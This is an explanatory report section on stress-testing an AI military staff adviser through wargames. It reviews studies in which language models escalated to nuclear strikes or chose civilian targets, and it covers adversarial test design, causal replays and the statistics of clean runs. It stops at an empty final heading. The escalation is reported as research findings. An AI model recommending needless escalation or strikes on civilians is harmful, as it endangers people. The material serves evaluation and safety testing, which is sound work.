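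Menus can also bias a game. Half of the 30 actions in Drinkall's menu were military strikes, with five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall concedes that this may have encouraged aggression. A menu also prevents testers from seeing any failure that isn't on it. The staff adviser writes its own options, so its worst mistake may be to omit one or to describe a guess as a fact. If testers give it a list that already includes "wait", they can't find out whether it would have left that option out. They should let it write freely when they are searching for new failures and use a fixed menu when they want to count how often a known failure occurs.

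### An adversary who may win

In July and August 2002, the American armed forces held their largest joint experiment up to that time. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 personnel took part at 25 locations, alongside computer-simulated forces. The exercise cost $250 million and was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new concept of war in which an American force, Blue, would quickly overwhelm an enemy. Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy, Red.

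Van Riper listed the limits on his freedom in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Blue's carriers were already in the Gulf when play began, and the controllers had not let Red lay mines or use merchant vessels to fire on ships as the carriers arrived. Red could not start a significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because Blue's support cell lacked the staff to run around the clock. The controllers rewrote the night rules twice in the first days, and one version let Blue, but not Red, start a fight on land at night. Blue could also fire interceptor missiles that the navy did not expect to receive until 2008, a year after the date of the scenario.

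On 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and began giving orders to Red's chief of staff. Real troops were due to land, and Blue had not yet cleared the way for them. One plan that day was for Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If that failed, the controllers would turn the defences off themselves. Van Riper wrote that from then on Blue was no longer facing a thinking enemy commander.

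He was an interested party, but Joint Forces Command also concedes in its own report that the controllers eventually restricted Red until they had scripted the end of the exercise. The command describes the exercise in the same report as the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. The exercise was extensive, but it had no adaptive enemy after 29 July, so it could not properly assess whether Blue could beat one.

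The controllers had a reasonable motive, since thousands of people had come to train and could not go home after a few days. A teaching game can restore sunk ships without harm. The mistake was to keep treating the result as evidence about the concept. The controllers could have recorded Red's success as a finding, ended that game and started another for the landings, with a label stating that Red was under orders.

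Software makes it easier to let the adversary win, because a lost game uses only computing time. But the tester still has to choose an aggressive adversary. In Payne's alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the game ended after 19 turns. Claude escalated as far as a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, while GPT-5.2 escalated much less and lost. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would not have known how it behaves when an opponent exploits its restraint.

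The team playing against the staff adviser should include people who have studied its earlier mistakes and are allowed to tamper with the reports it reads. They need the authority to keep going even if they ruin the exercise. If an official can step in whenever the adviser is doing badly, the games will show how it performs with protection it won't have in real use.

### Who decides what happened

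The most damaging ruling of Millennium Challenge concerned Red's missile attack on Blue's fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged that the attack had sunk or disabled several major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they arrived at this number by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue.

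The computer model was also at fault. It overstated the attack's effectiveness because it did not let Blue's defensive missiles shoot down missiles that Red launched from aircraft. When this was discovered, the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recalculated, which reduced Blue's losses by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. Correcting the error, recalculating and publishing both figures is the right way to treat a suspect result. Recalculation could not have tested the controllers' figure, because that figure depended on what the exercise needed.

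Human umpires can judge moves that the rules don't cover, but a second umpire may rule differently, which makes a failure hard to reproduce. Payne instead used a program that applied the same rules every turn. Anyone can rerun it, but it could only handle moves on the escalation ladder.

Language models might offer the flexibility of a human umpire at lower cost. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports on a pilot game, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, held in Norway on 28 November 2025. AI produced a coherent story when it played the whole wargame without people, but it made critical procedural errors. When it assisted human players, it explained the rules well but applied them less well. It followed the rules much better after staff rewrote them in a structured format. The centre's announcement gives no error rates, so a designer can't tell from it how often an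 AI umpire would still make mistakes.

People who enjoy a convincing story may not check whether it breaks the rules. In the George Mason game, a human gamemaster checked each of the model's moves for obvious errors, but some still reached the players. The model offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy. It also declared a safety zone under a 1974 maritime convention that does not provide for such zones, and the Latvian attaché had to point this out. If an error like that decides a game, the testers may attribute the umpire's failure to the player.

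People with no stake in whether the staff adviser is approved should make the rulings, and they should write down the rules for judging its recommendations before they see any. When the rules don't cover a case, two umpires can rule separately and record any disagreement.

### How many games, and how long

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of games, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent games is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure that occurs in one game in twenty, that chance is about 66 per cent in 21 games and about 99 per cent in 90.

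These figures assume that the failure is equally likely in every game. Suppose instead that it can happen in only one of seven scenarios, and occurs in one in twenty games of that scenario. If 21 games were spread evenly, only three would use that scenario, and the chance of seeing the failure would fall to 14 per cent. Payne had seven scenarios and six possible pairings of models, counting each model against itself, so 21 games could cover at most half of the 42 combinations. He says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to be statistically confident of every finding. The players also remembered earlier turns and reacted to them, so his 329 turns can't be counted as 329 independent trials.

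Testers who do not know where to look for failures should start with a few games in each of many scenarios, then replay the scenarios that produced near misses. This search is efficient, but its failure rate is not a meaningful estimate of the rate in ordinary work, because the testers chose scenarios that were already going badly.

The staff adviser's limit shows why testers have to search in this way. Suppose the model makes a harmful recommendation in exactly 1 in 2,000 consultations, consultations are independent, and each game contains ten of them. Twenty-one games of ordinary crises would have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful recommendation. Testers will find more of them by using false reports, short deadlines and a determined opponent.

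Some failures also take time to develop. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. Testers who stopped that game after ten turns would have missed this. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from striking each dual-use or civilian target, based on past attacks. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall stresses that these estimates are rough, but the rise appeared in all three models.

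Games with human players can rarely be run that many times. The institute at George Mason needed 15 senior officers for a single game. It makes sense to run many games between machines first and save human players for scenarios where human behaviour matters most, such as a tired reviewer reading a persuasive recommendation.

### What to write down

Payne's simulation included accidents. Whenever a player took a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher, and only that player would know it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such an accident, after choosing a final warning (950) in one game and a nuclear campaign (725) in the other. Payne could tell because the 90 items of data he recorded per turn included both the choice and the outcome. The two are easy to confuse, and several footnotes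 in his paper describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

The prompt in the George Mason game called for two or three sentences of rationale per turn. The model used them to describe what each move achieved, so the reviewers couldn't tell which alternatives it had considered or why it had rejected them. Wolfe recommends requesting both in future prompts. A model's explanation may not give the true cause of its choice, but investigators can test it.

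For each of the staff adviser's games, the testers should keep the model version, the full prompt, every report the model received, its complete list of options, any random events, and every ruling with its reason. Without these, nobody can replay a failure to confirm it.

The adversary's team should write its own debrief. Van Riper's is a good model because he rated how far each restriction would distort the assessment. He thought the biased news broadcasts in the game would make little difference, for example, but that the ban on night attacks would make a significant one. He finished the debrief on 12 August 2002, but few outsiders could read it for more than two decades. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a researcher requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it after 11 years and a review by five agencies. The ministry should send the adversary's debrief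 to the safety case's reviewers at the same time as the official report.

### What the games have revealed

The best-known number from Payne's experiment, 95 per cent, has circulated with two meanings. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats, then quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. His paper contains both figures, each representing 20 of 21 games. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 20. In 20 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on the ladder, where 450 is the value for a tactical nuclear strike.

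That last count may include games with nuclear threats but no nuclear use, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne mentions three occasions on which a player threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike may be slightly below 20. It is accurate to say that 95 per cent of games reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above.

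The figures for single models are lower, since one player was enough to take a game over the line.

| Model | Games won against other models | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | Twice, through simulated accidents |

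The games support claims about what each model can do. Claude Sonnet 4 can threaten to destroy cities to win territory. GPT-5.2 can turn from restraint to nuclear strikes as a deadline approaches. Gemini 3 Flash can order a nuclear attack on an enemy's population, which it did on the fourth turn of a game about a feared first strike. Gemini gave that order only once, so the game needs to be replayed before anyone relies on the result. Payne has published his code and results. Later, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) widened the subject beyond escalation to include decisions on proliferation and arms control.

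Payne also reports that no model chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 decisions. Like a clean run, this result shows only that concessions were rare under the game's rules, which took territory from the less aggressive side.

Comparisons between models hold only for the conditions in which they played. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A ministry that wanted the more restrained model would have to know how often its staff works under a deadline.

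Drinkall's comparison uses more games. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one strike on a civilian target in 20 of its 30 games, GPT-4o in about a third of its games, and Gemini-2.5 in five. The gap between LLaMA-3.1 and each of the other models is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5. The three models did not differ reliably in how often they struck dual-use sites, and the region made little difference to strikes on civilians.

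These strikes look less serious when counted per action than per game. Six nations taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 actions per game. A player who picked from the menu at random would strike civilian targets 42 times. LLaMA-3.1 did so 3.5 times on average and Gemini-2.5 0.9 times, so all three models avoided civilian targets in the great majority of their actions. But in at least some games, each model chose a hospital, a refugee camp or another civilian site when lawful military targets were on the same menu.

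## Finding out what caused a failure

Testers can see from the record of a game what a model did, but seldom why. Suppose the staff adviser needlessly ranks a naval deployment first in a game with a mistranslated radio message, a one-hour deadline and a brief that asks for "firm options". Any of these could have caused the error, as could the model's training or some combination. The ministry can easily fix a bad translation, but a model that escalates whenever time is short may be no use to a crisis staff.

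### The model and its set-up

A language model always responds to a particular prompt under particular rules, so a failure in a game is a finding about the model and the test set-up together. The failure might not occur with a different model or in a different game.

GPT-5.2 showed restraint against a copy of itself in Payne's alliance scenario, but a game between Claude and Gemini in the same scenario reached a threat to destroy cities and ended in 16 turns. The scenario alone therefore did not cause the escalation. But small changes to a set-up can matter as much. In a small informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play both sides of a confrontation, changing only the countries' names. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs as the United States, but never struck the United States in 12 runs as China. In a related test, its willingness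 to strike depended on the nationality of the civilians who would die, but this did not hold for Opus 5.5, another Claude model.

Payne anticipated the complaint that his Cold War setting had primed the models. He replied that models with identical briefings behaved very differently. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not how much the set-up contributed, because all 21 games shared the same basic rules. Those rules rewarded escalation, and some prompts urged it. In the first-strike scenario, for example, success required "decisive nuclear action". Threats against cities gained little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so players who wanted to gain territory with such threats had a reason to use one. In one game, Claude cited the prompt's warning that "this opportunity may not come again" as a reason for threatening a strategic strike.

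### Reproducing the failure and changing one factor

Once testers have ruled out an umpire's mistake, they should try to reproduce the failure. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest pausing a game just before an escalation and rerunning it several times from there. If the model escalates every time, something in the situation is probably causing it. If the model escalates only once in 40 replays, the failure is still real, but testers will need many more replays to learn what makes it more likely.

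Suppose the staff adviser ranks the deployment first in 20 of 40 replays. The testers then change only one factor and replay the same moment another 40 times.

| Change to the original game (invented figures) | Deployment ranked first, out of 40 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Correct translation of the radio message | 8 |
| Six hours to respond instead of one | 18 |
| Neutral brief instead of a request for "firm options" | 17 |

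A drop from 20 to 8 would rarely happen by chance, so the translation matters. The two smaller drops could easily be chance. Because the search started from a failure, these figures can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary work.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, applied this method to the game that Rivera and colleagues designed. One small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight nations, with ten games per condition. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. With the temperature back at 1, telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

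These results identify things that reduce escalation in that game, but not what caused the escalation. An instruction to consider de-escalation might offset a bias the model acquired in training, or it might offset the influence of the goals the game gave each nation.

Changing one factor at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose a short deadline and a request for firm options are each enough to make the staff adviser escalate. If testers remove each factor in turn, the other still causes escalation, so the failure rate hardly changes and both factors look harmless. The last two rows of the table would look much the same. To detect this, testers have to remove both factors in the same set of replays.

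### Other models, other wordings

Testers should next try to reproduce the failure with reworded prompts and other models, since a factor's effect can differ between models. *LLM CHESS* (2025) had o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini play chess against an opponent that moved at random. When the researchers removed the option to request a list of legal moves, one model's score fell from 61.7 to 36.7 per cent and the other's rose from 73.3 to 86.7. With 30 games per condition, the rise may be due to chance, but the first model's result is not enough to conclude that the list helps the second.

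A smaller model from the same family is not a reliable stand-in either. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared how readily models "escalate", meaning hand a decision to a person. The thresholds for doing so differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 between two Qwen3.5 models. A ministry that relies on the staff adviser to hand back cases outside its operating context would have to measure how readily the version it intends to deploy does so.

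If a failure recurs in many models, a quirk of one product can't explain it. Rivera and colleagues saw a significant initial escalation in all five models they tested, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from Xu and colleagues for 12 newer models. But models from different companies learn from much of the same published writing. If researchers also test them in similar games, adding more models won't show how much of the failure comes from the writing and how much from the game.

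The testers should then state the limits of their finding, so that readers can see which claims the games support and which tests are missing. For the staff adviser, they might report that this version, at this point in this game, ranked a needless deployment first in half of the replays with a mistranslated message and in a fifth of those with a correct one. They might add that the difference persisted across five rewordings of the prompt, that one of two other models also showed it, and that nobody had tried other crises.

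### Why do models escalate in wargames?

Researchers still disagree about what caused the best-known failure in this field. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer language models' training data as a plausible explanation. Classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, but far fewer authors have written about how to stop a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn a distorted picture. Rivera and colleagues suggested something similar two years earlier and said it needed testing.

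Payne points to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. He thinks this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out, so a deadline could overcome the reluctance. Even then, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Panda and Reddie say he holds nearly the opposite view, that this training produces escalation. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove his hypothesis, because the cause might lie in the underlying model. He also suggests that Cold War literature may be one reason the models treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, so his account is compatible with Panda and Reddie's.

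In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from the game. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first case, the players set their own agendas and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third case, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

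League and Dawson say that the three cases, with only "a few runs each", cannot distinguish between the explanations. If they had played three games with the assigned goal and three without, and exactly three of the six had turned nuclear, those three would all fall in the same group by chance one time in ten. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since players wrote their own moves and chose their own goals, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

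Their hypothesis fits a weakness in the earlier work. Even the "neutral" scenario that Rivera and colleagues used included some nations assigned to change the world order and others that wanted to preserve it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study models without conflicting goals.

Other games have produced restraint, but the reasons are just as hard to establish. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, describes simulations of conflicts between the United States, China and Russia in which escalation often stayed limited. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Any of these, or the scenarios themselves, could explain why his results differ from Payne's.

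*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports 60 runs of a game based on the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which 93 per cent of the paths ended in de-escalation. The real crisis also ended that way, and any large language model will have been trained on accounts of it, so the players may have been repeating history. League and Dawson saw this in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game.

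The explanations are compatible. Strategic literature might make escalation a familiar option, feedback training might make a model less likely to choose it, and an assigned goal might override that training. If goals are the trigger, the failure would still count against the model, because Rivera and colleagues expect people who use such systems in practice to give them goals, as the minister who wants firm options does.

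### Whether machines can play a wargame

Panda and Reddie also object to the method. They define wargaming as a way of studying human judgement under strategic conditions, so they consider a game between language models a category error. In their view, such a game treats strategy as a search for the best move and reveals little about how people would conduct a nuclear crisis, though they accept that researchers can learn about the models from it.

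League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about people, but they want to widen the definition to cover any decision-maker. They expect future decisions to come from people and AI working together, in which case a game without the AI would misrepresent the team.

The dispute matters less for a safety case, because the ministry is testing the staff adviser and the games provide evidence about the adviser. Panda and Reddie's objection would apply if officials used the same games to forecast what a rival government would do.

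### What repetition cannot correct

Repeating a game with a built-in flaw, such as the compliant leadership in the Global War Game of 2000, only makes the error look more precise. League and Dawson also apply this to the players, arguing that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand games with that model won't reveal them.

If a share *p* of games escalate, the 95 per cent margin of error after *n* independent games is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a rate of 50 per cent, that is 14 percentage points after 50 games and 3 after 1,000. The formula accounts only for chance variation in which games escalate. Suppose the staff adviser escalates in 50 per cent of games with the testers' prompt, but in 20 per cent on average across the prompts that real officers would write. A thousand games with the testers' prompt would give 50 per cent, plus or minus 3, with no sign of the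 lower figure. Running a hundred games with each of ten officers' prompts would take the same number of games and give an estimate much closer to 20 per cent.

Whether the model's own tendencies count as a distortion depends on the purpose of the games. An analyst using a model to predict human leaders wants to remove those tendencies, and so has to compare its play with something outside the model. League and Dawson suggest human players, historical cases and calculated best strategies, though they note that there is no record of a nuclear war to compare with. For a tester writing a safety case, the tendencies are what the games should measure, and the distortions to look for come from the prompt, the rules and the scoring.

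### An experiment with four conditions

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the effects of the two differences between their games and Payne's. One fixed version of one model would play the same scenario with either free or listed moves, and with either self-chosen or assigned goals. Existing games cover only three of the four combinations.

| | Players choose their own goals | The game assigns a goal |
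|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | League and Dawson: no war | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a list | Not yet played | Payne: nuclear use in nearly every game |

The stakes and rules in Payne's prompts made clear what counted as winning, even though the prompts did not state an objective outright, so his games belong in the right-hand column. The table suggests that a list of moves is not necessary for escalation, since League and Dawson's players escalated without one. It cannot show whether a list alone is enough to cause escalation. Comparing the cells is also risky because the scenarios differed and League and Dawson do not name their model.

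The number of games depends on the size of the difference that the experimenters want to detect. Suppose they want to tell an escalation rate of 20 per cent from one of 50 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists (two-sided significance) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one if it does (power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions uses 1.96 for that significance level, 0.84 for that power, and 0.35 as the average of the two rates:

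*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 38.4

Rounded up, this is 39 independent games per condition, or 156 for all four, which is in line with League and Dawson's estimate of a few hundred runs. Smaller differences take many more games to detect. Distinguishing 20 per cent from 30 per cent, for example, takes 294 games per condition.

Thirty-nine games per condition are enough to compare two conditions, but not to establish reliably how the two factors combine. Suppose a list of moves and an assigned goal each raise the rate from 20 to 50 per cent, and using both raises it no further. Detecting that pattern with the same power would take about 80 games per condition, or 320 in total.

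Each game must start with no memory of earlier ones, and counts as one result however many turns it lasts. The experimenters should decide in advance what they will count, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. Only moves that players make freely, rather than choose from a list, need a scorer, so an apparent effect of the list could come from the scoring. To guard against this, someone can rewrite the moves from all four conditions as plain summaries, which scorers can judge without knowing which condition each came from.

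The instruction "Resolve the dispute on your terms" both gives Red a goal and tells it to prevail. A fifth condition, in which Red's goal is to keep trade flowing across the border, would help separate the effects of the two, but would require 39 more games.

If escalation rose only when the game assigned a goal, League and Dawson's explanation would gain support. If it were common in all four conditions, neither goals nor lists could be the main cause, and training would become a more likely cause. To find out which part of training was responsible, researchers need to compare models that differ in training and little else. Rivera and colleagues came close by including GPT-4-Base, which had not gone through feedback training. From a neutral start, about 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, while GPT-4 took no nuclear action at all. This fits Payne's view that feedback training restrains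 a model. But GPT-4-Base also had no training in following instructions, and its prompts left out the record of past actions because including it would have made them too long.

### Acting before the cause is known

A developer can respond to a failure before this dispute is settled, and the quickest way is to restrict how the system is used. The ministry could have a translator check every foreign message before the staff adviser receives it, and could bar the adviser from crises that leave less than an hour to respond. Since the cause is uncertain, the restriction should cover more than the one case that failed. It also works better if software enforces it than if tired officers have to remember it. The drawback is that the staff can't use the adviser when they are busiest.

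The developer can also try a repair, such as a new instruction, a different setting or further training. Elbaum and Panter consider calls to restrict these models premature because such simple changes worked so well. Their de-escalation instruction reduced nuclear actions to zero, but the ten original games had included only about six, and a single bad game could have produced them all. Lowering the temperature can even do harm, because it makes a model's most likely answer more frequent. If the staff adviser's most likely answer is already the needless deployment, it will tend to recommend that more often at a lower temperature.

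After a repair, testers should replay the games that failed, because a repair that doesn't fix those is useless. But success in the replays is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the staff adviser fails one time in five in every scenario. If testers play 50 scenarios once each, it will fail in about ten. If they replay those ten without changing anything, it will succeed in about eight. A developer who had made a worthless repair before the replays would think it had fixed 80 per cent of the failures.

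The developer has also usually adjusted the repair until the model behaved well in the old scenarios. A model trained further on those scenarios may have learned to hold back when it reads about a fishing fleet and a garbled radio message, but may still escalate over a drifting mine. Likewise, retesting GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have missed how it behaves as a deadline approaches.

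A retest therefore needs fresh scenarios, written by people who did not work on the repair and kept from the developer until the repair is final. Both the old and repaired versions should play them, because the new scenarios may be easier. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 50 to 20 per cent still takes 39 games per version. *Act or Escalate?* offers a good model. After further training improved decisions about when to hand a case to a person, the researchers checked that the improvement carried over to other subjects, wordings and penalties for error. However, their tasks were yes-or-no predictions, which are much simpler than advice in a crisis. Elbaum and Panter tested their changes only on the neutral scenario and one small model.

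Some of the fresh scenarios should call for a firm response, because an adviser that always recommends waiting would pass every test for needless escalation. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game had no way to measure whether the nations achieved their other objectives. If the repaired adviser fails the retest and the developer uses the results to improve it, the next retest needs new scenarios.

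## Judging a run in which nothing went wrong

Suppose the repaired staff adviser plays every fresh scenario, 300 games in all, without making a harmful recommendation. That is far too few games to show that the model meets the ministry's limit of 1 harmful recommendation in 2,000 consultations.

### The rule of three

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers know *n* and want to know how high *p* could still be. By convention, they rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate left open is therefore the one at which

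(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large *n* this upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean, independent trials | Highest failure rate still open |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| About 6,000 | 1 in 2,000, the staff adviser's limit |
| About 60,000 | 1 in 20,000, the limit without credit for human review |

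No model made a concession in Payne's 21 games. Even if those games had been independent trials, models might still make one in up to 13 per cent of games under the same rules.

The staff adviser's limit applies per consultation, and a game may contain ten consultations. If those ten were independent, 600 clean games would be enough, but the adviser remembers what it recommended earlier in the game. Testers can avoid this problem by counting each game as one trial. The share of games with at least one harmful recommendation can't be smaller than the share of consultations that produce one, so 6,000 clean games support the limit however the consultations within a game affect each other.

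This bound has a confidence level of 95 per cent, which means that an adviser over the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. It is easily misread as a 95 per cent probability that the adviser meets its limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress how different these two kinds of confidence are, although people base decisions on both. If twenty developers each submitted an adviser that failed in exactly 1 game in 2,000, on average one of the twenty would complete 6,000 games without a failure.

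The test can also reject a good adviser. One that failed in 1 game in 4,000, half as often as the limit allows, would get through 6,000 games without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. The ministry could instead allow one failure in about 9,500 games, which gives the same upper bound, but it must decide this before the games begin. If it extends the run only after seeing a failure, a bad adviser gets a second chance to pass, and its chance of passing can exceed 5 per cent.

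### How far a result should change an opinion

An official who already doubts the adviser may also ask how much a clean run should reassure her. She can measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean run if the system is unsafe divided by the probability of one if it is safe. Multiplying her earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives her new odds.

Suppose an unsafe adviser fails in 1 game in 2,000 and a safe one in 1 in 4,000. The unsafe adviser would complete 6,000 games without a failure 5 per cent of the time, and the safe one 22 per cent of the time. The safe adviser is therefore about 4.5 times as likely to produce such a run. An official who thought the two equally likely beforehand should put the chance that the adviser is safe at 82 per cent. After 300 games without a failure, she should put it at only 52 per cent.

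Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this ratio to calculate which claims a test of a given size can support. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its contribution is to apply existing mathematics to AI tests. Kaur describes that mathematics as elementary, since it builds on a 1983 medical paper about the rule of three. Kaur compares an unsafe model with one that causes harm half as often, because a 50 per cent reduction is the most common claim in safety reports.

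| What a clean run should achieve | Unsafe model fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold towards safety | 138 trials | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every row at a harm rate of 1 per cent, only the first row at 0.1 per cent, and none at 0.01 per cent. Kaur therefore disagrees with people who dismiss safety benchmarks, because a clean result on a few hundred prompts is real evidence about common harms, though almost none about rare ones.

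The size of the shift the ministry needs depends on how bad its mistakes would be. If it considers deploying an unsafe adviser a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift. For the staff adviser's limit, that takes about 18,400 clean games.

Running a bigger test is not enough for the rarest harms. Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 independent trials are feasible. With that many trials, a clean run less than doubles the odds of safety when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. If the ministry set its separate limit for advice that leads to open fire at one in a million, the rule of three would require three million clean games, so the safety case would have to rely on other evidence.

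### A clean run against one failure

One of Kaur's results seems to contradict the usual view that a single failure outweighs any number of successes. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The figures below are for AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, and again compare an unsafe model with one that fails half as often. Kaur's table gives only the size of each shift, so the direction is added here.

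| Failure rate of the unsafe model | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits towards safe | 2.8 bits towards safe |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits towards safe | 0.9 bits towards safe |
| 0.1% | 0.4 bits towards safe | 0.6 bits towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards safe | 0.96 bits towards unsafe |

If the unsafe rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent, a single failure counts against the model, but a clean run is stronger evidence in its favour. Below that range, the failure is the stronger evidence. Above it, the clean run is still stronger, but even one failure is evidence of safety. For example, a model that fails 1 per cent of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a model that fails only once is probably the better one.

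This comparison concerns how often a model fails. Kaur treats whether a model can fail at all as a separate question, because games without failures provide almost no evidence about it. How strongly a reproduced failure shows that a model can fail depends on how often the test procedure would produce a false alarm.

### If the safe model is better than half as bad

Kaur's figures depend on defining a safe model as one that fails half as often as the unsafe one. The table below recalculates them for the staff adviser, with an unsafe failure rate of 1 in 2,000 and four definitions of "safe".

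| Failure rate of the safe adviser | Shift towards safety after 6,000 clean games | Clean games needed for a tenfold shift | Largest shift towards "unsafe" from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,222 (nine-tenths) | 1.35 times | 46,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 4,000 (half) | 4.5 times | 9,200 | 2 times |
| 1 in 20,000 (a tenth) | 15 times | 5,100 | 10 times |
| Never | 20 times | 4,600 | No limit |

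Kaur's conclusions about clean runs hold up well if a safe model is expected to be much better than an unsafe one. Assuming that the safe model has a harm rate of zero, rather than half the unsafe model's rate, only halves the number of trials needed, so a suite of 2,100 prompts is still far too small for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Distinguishing a slightly unsafe model from a slightly safe one takes many more trials, and a ministry shouldn't expect a wargame to make that distinction.

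The value of a single failure is much more sensitive to the choice. In Kaur's figures, one failure carries at most one bit of evidence that a model is unsafe, but that maximum depends on the assumption that the safe model fails half as often. If it fails a tenth as often, the maximum rises to 3.3 bits, and the point at which a clean run of 520 trials becomes the stronger result moves from 0.13 to 0.25 per cent. A developer who quotes Kaur to play down an observed failure should have to say how often a safe system would fail.

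### What a failed attack is worth

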